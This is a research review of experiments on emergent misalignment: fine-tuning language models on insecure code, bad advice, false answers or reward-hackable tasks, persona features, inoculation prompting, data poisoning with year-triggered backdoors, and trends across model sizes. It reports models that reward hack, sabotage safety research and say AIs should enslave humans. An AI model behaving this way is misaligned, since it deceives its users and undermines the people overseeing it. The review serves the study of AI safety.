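Simple classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from the network's internal state, whichever agent it was imitating. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the network computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the persona. If large models work the same way, fine-tuning on false answers could change which answer a model gives while leaving the true one recoverable from its internal state.

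Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest support for character inference, and it changes the model's parameters. But it doesn't compare model sizes, and the researchers don't know which features define the persona. The model may have learned something as shallow as a style of answer, such as saying "no", which is often correct on TruthfulQA because many of the questions contain a false assumption.

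The false answers were also popular misconceptions, so Alpaca could have taken on the character of someone ignorant, without any wish to deceive. That explanation fits less well with the result in *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), which found that training a model on harmless statements it believes to be false can make it broadly misaligned.

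## When flawed data is read as a sign of bad intent

Premise 3 makes two claims. The first is that training a model on narrow flawed data can make it behave badly elsewhere, which many experiments support. The second is that this happens because the model takes the flaws as a sign of bad intent. The main evidence for the second claim comes from experiments where researchers kept the flawed answers but changed the apparent reason for them.

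### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The replies contained only code, and neither the requests nor the replies mentioned security. Their *Nature* article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports that GPT-4o then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks.

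The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate GPT-4o judge scored the answers for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. Its misaligned answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and recommendations to commit crimes.

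The 20% figure depends heavily on which questions are asked. Nadaf points out that the rate was only 6% on a larger set of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rates also shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or cut-off. Comparing a model with its control in the same experiment is therefore much more reliable than comparing rates across papers.

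Fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause misalignment, since models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't either. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests but volunteered harmful answers to innocent questions.

This makes it unlikely that the model has simply forgotten its safety training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) discusses that explanation and notes in its favour that fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause a little misalignment. But Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which has no safety training, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests.

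### What the benign-purpose control shows

In the benign-purpose control, the user asks for the insecure code for an innocent reason. This control kept every assistant reply the same, yet it removed the effect in GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect comes from the assistant's perceived intent and not just from the content of its replies.

The control shows that insecure code is not enough by itself. But it changes more than the apparent intent. Insecure code is a good answer when the user asks for it, so the control compares an assistant that fails its user with one that does what its user wants. We can't conclude from this whether a model would react differently to a well-meaning failure and a malicious one.

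The new request also makes the reply much easier to predict. Suppose the original model would give a particular insecure reply with probability 0.01 after an ordinary request and 0.5 after a request for insecure code. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it falls from 4.6 to 0.7. Training then needs to change the model much less, regardless of what the model infers about anyone's motives.

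Character inference predicts the same result. Suppose a malicious assistant would answer an ordinary request with insecure code 90% of the time, and a well-meaning one 5% of the time. Each such reply multiplies the odds of malice by 18. But if the user asks for insecure code, both assistants will nearly always provide it, so the reply is evidence of neither character. The control is therefore consistent with models inferring intent, but it would probably have come out the same way if they didn't.

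Later tests found some misalignment in the control as well. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training with GPT-4.1, which then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the questions were wrapped in classroom wording that resembled the training requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. The innocent reason had not stopped GPT-4.1 from learning broadly harmful behavior, but had mostly limited that behavior to a context that standard tests don't include. For GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%, so the original result for that model stands.

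Nadaf's results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, are more puzzling. He measured how far the first training step moved the model toward misaligned answers on unrelated questions. Unexplained insecure code moved it further than the same code with an educational reason on 69% of 75 groups of questions. The first step changes each trainable parameter by the same amount, so the difference doesn't come just from one dataset causing a larger update. But the difference was only about 7% of the movement that both datasets caused, and ordinary harmless chat moved the model further in the same direction than insecure code did.

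The difference also did not appear in the models' answers. After 375 steps, models trained on unexplained insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version. The experiment used one fairly small model, and misalignment was weak overall, so it doesn't overturn the result on GPT-4o. But the best-known evidence for perceived intent may not hold for every model.

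### Telling the model to misbehave during training

Inoculation prompting extends the idea behind the control. Researchers add to each training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when they test the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, this model gave far fewer misaligned answers than a model trained on the same code with no such instruction.

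Announcing malice prevents misalignment, as does giving an innocent purpose, which is odd if the innocent purpose works by making the assistant look well-meaning. A third instruction, which described the model as honest and helpful except that its code often contains a subtle error, also worked. A very similar instruction that left out the error did not. The successful instructions imply quite different motives, but all of them lead the model to expect the flawed replies.

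Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by "explaining away" the malicious intent that the model perceives in the data. If an instruction already accounts for the bad replies, those replies are weak evidence of how the assistant behaves without that instruction. Tan and colleagues also give a more mechanical explanation: less surprising data puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

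Inoculation works just as well on behaviour with no moral content, where there is no bad intent to explain away. This favours the mechanical explanation. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalized Spanish, it learned to write capitalized Spanish. When they added an instruction to speak Spanish, it still learned to use capitals but almost never spoke Spanish in the test.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar result for restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores, so the model learned a false shortcut. It relied on the shortcut much less if the training instructions had told it to give such reviews higher scores. Instructions about an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, were much less effective at reducing this reliance.

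Wichers and colleagues also tested whether the instructions that best elicit a behaviour before training also best prevent the model from learning it. In four of five cases, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat on coding tasks, but some still reduced cheating after training. So predictability explains a lot of the effect, though perhaps not all of it. Small changes in wording also mattered. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct reduced flattery much more than telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct. A model reasoning about what the instruction implied should treat these two wordings almost identically.

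Inoculated models can also still show the harmful behaviour when a prompt triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained with the "malicious, evil" instruction became misaligned when a test prompt described them as truth-seeking or honest. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. The inoculated models seem to have linked misbehaviour partly to being given an instruction about their character, even a flattering one.

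### Cheating for reward

The flawed answers discussed so far came from a dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, and training strengthens those that score highly. The model may learn to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in 2025 with coding tasks from Anthropic's training. As Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to cheat on the tests also tried to sabotage safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

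This is difficult to describe as inferring intent from someone else's labels, because no labeller wrote the bad answers. If the model infers anything, it infers the character of an assistant that cheats, and it can do that without inferring anything about whoever designed the score.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and it could pass these tests by exiting the program early or hard-coding the expected outputs. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those whose prompts called cheating acceptable were about as aligned as models that never learned to cheat. They note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in another replication.

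Their main experiment tested whether misalignment depends on what a model thinks cheating implies about an assistant. Before reinforcement learning, they trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find loopholes. The models came to describe reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of their own cheating. If misalignment depends on such beliefs, this training should have prevented it. But after learning to cheat, these models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

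Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents changed what the model said about cheating without breaking a deeper association between cheating and bad behaviour. In another experiment, documents that linked cheating to particular ethical stances led cheating models to adopt those stances. So associations from earlier training can shape what a model becomes, but what the model says about a behaviour is a poor guide to which association will have more influence.

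This is hard to square with a model that reasons from its opinion of cheating to a verdict on the assistant that cheats.

### Persona features

Evidence from inside the models bears more directly on character. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each tending to be active on a recognizable kind of text. They compared how active GPT-4o's features were before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected 1,000 of the 2.1 million features, mainly those whose activity had risen most. They turned each one up in the original model and down in the misaligned ones.

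The feature with the strongest effect is called the "toxic persona" because it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

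In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Turning up a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, sometimes name the character. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, its reasoning began to mention alternative personas, such as a "bad boy". *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models also rate themselves as more harmful, and that further training on good data mostly reverses this.

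These results are good evidence that misaligned models draw on representations of bad characters from pretraining, but weaker evidence of how training produces this effect. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that training amplifies these personas because they make the bad answers more probable and so reduce the loss. That could amount to inferring a character from its behaviour, but it doesn't require the model to consider why anyone gave the answers.

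### How many errors, and how obvious

The earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, suggested that a model's conclusion about its source should depend on the share of wrong answers. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect replies in sets of 6,000 to measure what share is enough to cause misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, but when only 25% of the health advice was bad. A weak supervisor that is right 70% of the time has a 30% error rate, which is above the level for health advice. So we can't count on weak labels having too few errors to cause misalignment, although a yes-or-no label conveys much less about its source's character than a page of bad health advice.

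Even these thresholds may be too high. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before any misalignment showed up in the answers. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 22% even when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Diluting bad data can therefore limit a model's misbehavior to certain kinds of prompts without removing it.

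Wang and colleagues wrote two sets of bad advice for each subject, one with obvious errors and one with subtle errors. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones were more technical and easier to miss. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more satirical answers, which were counted as incoherent.

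The difference between the effects of obvious and subtle errors is some of the better evidence for character inference. Obvious errors tended to activate features for sarcasm and satire, while subtle errors tended to activate a feature for understatement. Models trained on subtle errors were also less likely to recommend illegal acts. A model trained on absurd advice seems to partly take on the character of a joker, while more plausible bad advice seems to suggest a different character. These differences would be harder to explain if every kind of flawed data strengthened the same general trait.

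### A general trait or an inferred character

Soligo, Turner and their co-authors offer the main rival explanation. As Villegas-Suarez and colleagues summarize it, a model learns to be bad in general because this is easier to learn than bad behaviour confined to one subject. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to represent both the harmful behaviour and the condition that limits it to medicine. Strengthening an existing tendency toward harm fits the same examples without that condition. The model then behaves badly on other subjects because nothing in the training data discouraged it.

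In support of this, Soligo and co-authors found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice change internally in very similar directions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found no strong examples, as one would expect if the broad solution is the easy one, but their search doesn't rule out such a solution.

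Some findings that look like evidence for character inference fit this explanation equally well. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than the sum of each subject's effects. This could be because an assistant that gives bad advice about everything looks more malicious than one that is only bad at medicine. But a rule with four separate conditions is also harder to learn than a rule with one, which makes the model even more likely to learn the general solution.

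Nadaf also isolated a pattern of internal activity that depends on who is speaking. He had the model read identical replies, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and recorded the difference in activity. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Blocking the speaker pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared because there was nothing left to generalize, rather than because misalignment depends on how the model represents the speaker.

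Li and colleagues present the strongest evidence against the explanation that models adopt a single evil character, and it counts nearly as much against a single general trait. They tested models on 822 prompts and measured how close each prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal representations. Answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

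They also found that different kinds of flawed data do not always share an internal direction. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the direction for insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

Character inference can accommodate this if models learn how the assistant behaves in particular situations rather than a single character it has everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues' recipe experiment fits that version. They trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained poison only if they were for fish. The model then answered ordinary questions normally, but gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of remarks about being bored on a fishing trip. However, this version of character inference rules out very little, because it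 lets the character vary with any detail of the context.

The speed of recovery is another problem for the idea that models weigh evidence about character. Wang and colleagues undid the misalignment from 6,000 insecure examples with just 120 secure ones. A reader who gave every example equal weight would not change their mind about the assistant so quickly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly fast recovery but traced most of it to differences in reply length, which also suggests that surface features of the data can be mistaken for changes of character.

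On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of character inference, in which models learn representations of characters in pretraining and training on flawed replies strengthens whichever representations make those replies more likely. There is much less evidence that a model also works out the intent behind the data and then decides how to behave.

### Honest mistakes and knowing falsehoods

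The most direct test would compare honest mistakes with deliberate harm at the same error rate. No one appears to have published that experiment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues come closest, by comparing falsehoods that a model believes with falsehoods it doesn't.

They had a model write wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted these into five levels of wrongness. In the trivia data, a mild error puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. Across all four subjects, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became.

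This is roughly what character inference predicts, since an assistant that confidently says what it knows to be false is more likely to be a liar than one that makes a plausible mistake. But the model also gives such answers a low probability, so training has to change it more to produce them. The result also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtle errors do slightly more harm than obvious ones, though their data consisted mostly of advice and their scoring excluded satire.

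The second experiment kept the false claims the same and varied how they were presented. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent events and trained the model to give a false outcome for each. One set of answers simply asserted the falsehood, while the other described a coherent world in which it was true. Training on the coherent version instilled the false belief more deeply, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Models were most misaligned when they gave the false answer but still represented the truth internally.

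The same false claim can do more or less damage depending on whether the model believes it, which resembles the moral difference between a mistake and a lie. But belief can't fully explain the difference in harm, because the two sets of answers also differed in wording, and the coherent answers still did less harm at the same level of belief.

The model's own belief matters here, not the labeller's, which complicates the comparison with weak labels. A weak supervisor makes honest mistakes, but a student that knows the right answer is still being trained to say something it believes is false, just as if the supervisor had lied. If that disbelief causes the harm, the supervisor's good intentions would not prevent it, and a more knowledgeable student would disbelieve more of the errors. Burns and colleagues measured their students' accuracy but not their behaviour on unrelated questions, so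 their results don't show whether ordinary weak labels have this effect.

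## Whether larger models show more of this effect

The argument implies that larger models should become more misaligned than smaller ones when they train on the same flawed data. Researchers can test this prediction without establishing what causes the misalignment. Early reports from Betley and colleagues and Wang and colleagues supported it. Work from 2026 covers many more models, and its results are much less consistent.

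Even small models show emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which Turner and co-authors found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. The small-model result is a problem for the intent explanation, because Betley and colleagues would not expect weak models to infer malice. If they are right, something else causes the misalignment in very small models, and it could contribute to misalignment in large ones too.

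### Comparisons within one family

The fairest comparisons are between models in the same family, because they share much of their design and training. Most of the available comparisons come from three papers, each with its own scale.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, once on insecure code and once on secure code. The models completed 240 sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion for alignment from 0 to 10. The score gap is the secure-code model's average minus the insecure-code model's, so a positive gap means the insecure code made the model less aligned than the secure code did.

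*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* trained eight open models on 13 flawed datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. It measures the change in each behaviour as:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before training and 40% after, the shift is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A shift of 1 would mean the model always misbehaves after training.

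*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* compares the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after training on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 insecure code samples. The paper's harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on only the most harmful of ten answers to each test prompt.

The table also includes a result from Chua and co-authors, as Schreiber and Goldstein report it. Numbers are comparable only within a row, and only the shift measure has a coherence figure.

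| Family | Flawed data | Measure | Result by size | Loss of coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | Insecure code | Score gap | 4B: 0.00; 30B: 0.27; 235B: 1.12 | – |
| Llama 3, base | Insecure code | Score gap | 8B: 0.07; 70B: 1.53 | – |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | Insecure code | Score gap | 8B: 0.20; 70B: −0.02 | – |
| GPT-OSS | Insecure code | Score gap | 20B: −0.97; 120B: 0.23 | – |
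| Qwen3 | Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 8B: 0–9%; 32B: about 42% | – |
| Qwen3 | Average of 13 datasets | Shift | 8B: 0.24; 32B: 0.20 | 8B: 26.5 points; 32B: 12.9 points |
| Gemma 3 | Average of 13 datasets | Shift | 4B: 0.22; 12B: 0.22 | 4B: 16.7 points; 12B: 14.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Wrong trivia | Harm score | nano: 0.73; mini: 0.60; full: 0.80 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Harm score | nano: 0.21; mini: 0.56; full: about 0.40 | – |

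Larger models show more of the effect in some rows, but not consistently. The score gaps rise with size in three of the four families, though neither GPT-OSS model had a statistically significant gap in either of its two training runs. The instruction-tuned Llama models, which are the ones companies would deploy, show no increase with size. In the averages over 13 datasets, the two Gemma models are tied and the larger Qwen model is slightly less affected. GPT-4.1 shows no consistent trend with size in either row.

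Differences between families are also larger than most differences within them. Ministral 3, with 14 billion parameters, was the most susceptible of the eight models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, with an average shift of 0.57. Llama 3.3, five times its size, shifted by 0.31, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 by only 0.08.

### The models above 200 billion parameters

The best statistical evidence for a size trend comes from Schreiber and Goldstein, who added GPT-4o to their 12 open models and found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the score gap on insecure code. The largest models account for much of that correlation. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 235 billion, became significantly misaligned in both training runs. Among the nine models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, the rank correlation calculated from the published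 gaps is about 0.4, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest there may be a threshold at around 200 billion parameters. This would explain why Dickson, in an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, found low rates of misalignment and no significant relationship with size. If anything, Dickson's larger models were less misaligned.

The threshold is based on four models, though. One is GPT-4o, whose size was estimated by outsiders, and another is the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which became significantly misaligned in only one of two runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also count every parameter in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Counting only the active parameters would change how the models rank by size.

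### Bad examples in a prompt

Putting examples in a prompt avoids having to choose a training method that suits every model size. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) put 16 examples of bad medical, financial or sports advice in a model's prompt, then asked it open-ended questions on other subjects. In a second version, the examples were common misconceptions with no directly harmful content. Without examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers.

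The larger model was more misaligned in five of nine comparisons, less misaligned in one, and tied in three. Only two of the five involve large rates. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time after bad advice and 24.2% after misconceptions, compared with 12.5% and 15.9% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The other three come from Qwen3 Max, whose rate was about 1%, compared with zero for smaller Qwen models. Pro and Flash are also separate products, so size may not be the only relevant difference between them.

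Afonin and colleagues explain the misalignment as a conflict between giving safe answers and continuing the pattern in the prompt. When they told Gemini 3 Pro to put safety first, its misalignment rate after misconceptions fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, and when they told it to put the context first, the rate rose to 41.2%. A larger model could therefore do worse because it follows patterns more closely, without inferring why anyone wrote the examples.

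### Learning a bad behaviour faster

Other experiments find clearer size trends, but they measure something different. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. Some harmful examples complied with dangerous requests, others expressed strong political bias against Joe Biden, and others put a security hole in code only when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

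They scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during training. After five passes through the data, they fitted:

increase in score = constant + β × log(number of parameters)

The regression's constant could vary by model series and by share of harmful data. The slope β was 0.063 for dangerous requests and 0.040 for political bias, both statistically significant. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such work, ten times as many parameters would add about 0.15 and 0.09 to the scores, respectively. The slope for the security hole was 0.024, which could have been due to chance. By contrast, larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 learned less of the harmful behaviour, though this may be because the smallest version was unusually vulnerable.

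All of these tests measure the behaviour the model was trained on. For instance, a model trained to criticise Biden is tested on new questions about Biden. It could get the highest possible score and still behave well on every other subject, but emergent misalignment is the spread of harmful behaviour to other subjects. So the data-poisoning results show that larger models learn a harmful behaviour faster, but not whether they generalize it more broadly.

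Faster learning could still produce a misleading size trend in tests of emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly rises as the loss on the training data falls. If a larger model learns the flawed examples faster, it will have a lower loss than a smaller model after the same number of examples, and it will look more susceptible even if both would be equally misaligned at the same loss. Schreiber and Goldstein trained every model for one pass through the data, as did *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, so their comparisons don't rule this out.

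Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything, or that their safety training may be easier to remove. They propose checking whether the size trend is steeper for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. The same comparison would also be a useful test of the intent explanation, because a general gain in learning speed should appear in both kinds of behaviour.

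A size trend can also appear when the training data contains no flawed answers from anyone else. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters repeatedly learned from their own outputs, with the word "Excellent" as a fixed cue. Across all six sizes, the larger the model, the more its misalignment on harmful prompts increased, and the smallest model's misalignment fell. The paper attributes this to larger models responding more strongly to a cue in their context, which gives training a stronger effect to build on. Smaller models also complied with more of the harmful prompts before training, so they had less room to get worse.

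### Other differences between small and large models

Small models often become incoherent after fine-tuning, and most tests discard incoherent answers. Suppose that two models each give 100 harmful answers out of 1,000. All of the large model's answers are coherent, so its measured rate is 10%. The small model garbles 60 of its harmful answers and 240 of its harmless ones, which leaves 40 harmful answers out of 700, or 5.7%. The large model looks almost twice as misaligned only because the test discards the small model's incoherent answers.

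The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 rows show substantial coherence loss, but this doesn't always hide misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds no consistent link between the two. Small models can also lose ability, which could push the results in the opposite direction by making ignorance look like dishonesty. Gemma 3 4B lost almost six percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, while the 12B version gained about one.

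Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, matters at least as much as size in some of these results. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a score gap of 3.74 on insecure code, while its base version, which has the same number of parameters, had a gap of 1.82. For Llama, the base model had the larger gap. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 1.53, and the instruction-tuned model, which is also a slightly later version, scored −0.02. A comparison that mixes base models and assistants could therefore create a false size trend or hide a real one.

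The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, may be an even bigger problem. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, its score gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56, although it kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. In the GPT-4.1 comparison, the nano model used a learning rate multiplier of 0.1, and the two larger models used 2. This twentyfold difference could easily explain nano's low harm score on insecure code.

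Using one learning rate for every model doesn't solve the problem, because the same rate can be too high for one size and too low for another. Schreiber and Goldstein instead chose a rate for each model from standard rules of thumb, so training differed somewhat between their larger and smaller models.

Most of these experiments also use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and may not affect every kind of model equally. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, had an average shift of 0.001. The small shift may reflect ineffective training rather than resistance, because LoRA left untouched the part that carries information between words in 48 of the model's 64 layers.

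Differences between models can also be due to chance. The 70-billion-parameter base Llama had score gaps of 0.99 and 2.06 in two training runs that differed only in random seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* has only one run for each combination of model and dataset. Its error bars cover variation from the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs, so the small difference between its two Qwen3 models means very little.

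Automated judges also make errors. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's scores with human scores on 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6. Schreiber and Goldstein found roughly the same agreement between two AI judges. One gave the lowest or highest possible score 81% of the time, while the other did so only 39% of the time. Random errors of this kind would mostly make a size trend harder to detect. They would create a false trend only if they differed systematically between small and large models, for example because a judge mistook muddled answers for harmful ones.

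### Whether a larger model would confine the flaw

One could just as reasonably predict that larger models will be less misaligned. A larger model can represent finer distinctions, so it might learn to write insecure code when asked for code without changing its other behavior. A smaller model with cruder representations might only be able to learn to do harm in general.

Models trained on Bowen and colleagues' security-hole data learned to produce a flaw only under a certain condition, and larger models, if anything, learned this faster. But the data also included safe code for the year 2024, from which the models learned when not to produce the flaw. The usual datasets for emergent misalignment contain no such counterexamples.

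Without them, models tend to learn the broad solution, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al.) found to be more stable and more efficient. Afonin and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more susceptible to misalignment because they usually generalize better. Greater ability could thus help a model draw a fine distinction or find the simplest rule, and its effect on misalignment depends on which of these the training rewards.

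Large models tend to end up with the broad solution, even when they learn a narrow one first. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, had acquired at least 93% of the insecure-coding skill after eight of about 40 training steps, with no significant misalignment. It became misaligned as training on the same examples continued.

Even the apparent confinement may be partly an artefact of the test. Schreiber and Goldstein took models from before the misalignment appeared and told them, for example, to be evil or malicious. Under most of these instructions, Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and about twice the rate of a model trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much more like its secure-code version. A large model that passes the standard questions may therefore have learned either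 a narrow flaw or something broader that only certain prompts bring out, as Dubiński and colleagues found with GPT-4.1.

### How the trend depends on the data

Experiments with bad advice give the most support for misalignment increasing with model size. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their experiment with reckless medical advice, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.90, compared with 0.67 for insecure code. Chua and co-authors' Qwen3 result also supports an increase, in models well below 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no such increase between its two Qwen3 models, but it averages over 13 datasets, which could hide a trend in one of them.

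Some of the medical trend may still reflect fast learning rather than broad generalization. All 12 models became misaligned on the sentence-completion test, including the one with four billion parameters, but many of those sentences concern harm and safety, which is close to what reckless medical advice teaches. Only 7 of the 12 got significantly worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that is further from the training data. The correlation with size there was 0.72, which is weaker but still substantial, and is probably the better estimate of how size affects the spread to other subjects.

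For insecure code, the evidence supports at most an effect in very large models. Chua and co-authors found no misalignment in Qwen3 32B after training on insecure code, though the same model reached 42% after training on dangerous medical advice. One possible reason is that security holes are harder to recognize than dangerous medical advice, so a model that can't spot them would treat the dataset as mostly ordinary code. On this view, larger models become more misaligned because they are better at recognizing security holes. Inferring bad intent would require that ability, but so would strengthening an existing association between insecure code and harm through training.

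The remaining kinds of data show no consistent trend with model size. Wrong trivia affected the full GPT-4.1 most, but affected nano more than mini, even though nano's learning rate was much lower. For data that teaches models to cheat on harmless tasks, Schreiber and Goldstein report that Taylor and co-authors saw stronger misalignment in larger models, but that the effect was weak or absent in both Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B.

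An increase with model size would support the intent explanation more clearly if it depended on the apparent reason for the flaws in the code. Larger models should then react more strongly to unexplained insecure code, while the same code with an innocent reason should stay comparatively harmless at every size. None of the comparisons in the table tests code with an innocent reason, so even the clearest increases could equally occur because larger models learn faster, know more or generalize more readily.

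## Whether one capacity predicts the other

Premise 4 is that the same ability produces both weak-to-strong gains and emergent misalignment. No one appears to have published a study that measures both in the same models. For now, the case for the premise depends on how far results from one kind of experiment carry over to the other, and the two kinds differ considerably.

### The share of wrong answers

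Most weak labels on yes-or-no questions are right, while nearly every answer is bad in the datasets that usually cause emergent misalignment. How much this difference matters depends on how many wrong answers it takes to cause misalignment, and Wang and colleagues found very different thresholds for health advice and code. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on mixtures with 10% to 90% correct answers. In finance, health and law, misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and in coding the mixtures had almost no effect on misalignment. These thresholds are rough, because the paper is inconsistent about whether training does any harm when 10% to 25% of the answers are wrong.

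The share of errors seems to matter more than their number. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad advice. Training on a random 5% of them, about 295 examples, misaligned the model roughly as much as training on the full set. A set of 10,000 weak labels with a 20% error rate contains 2,000 wrong answers, almost seven times as many. If anything protects a student model trained on those labels from misalignment, it is probably the correct answers in the set.

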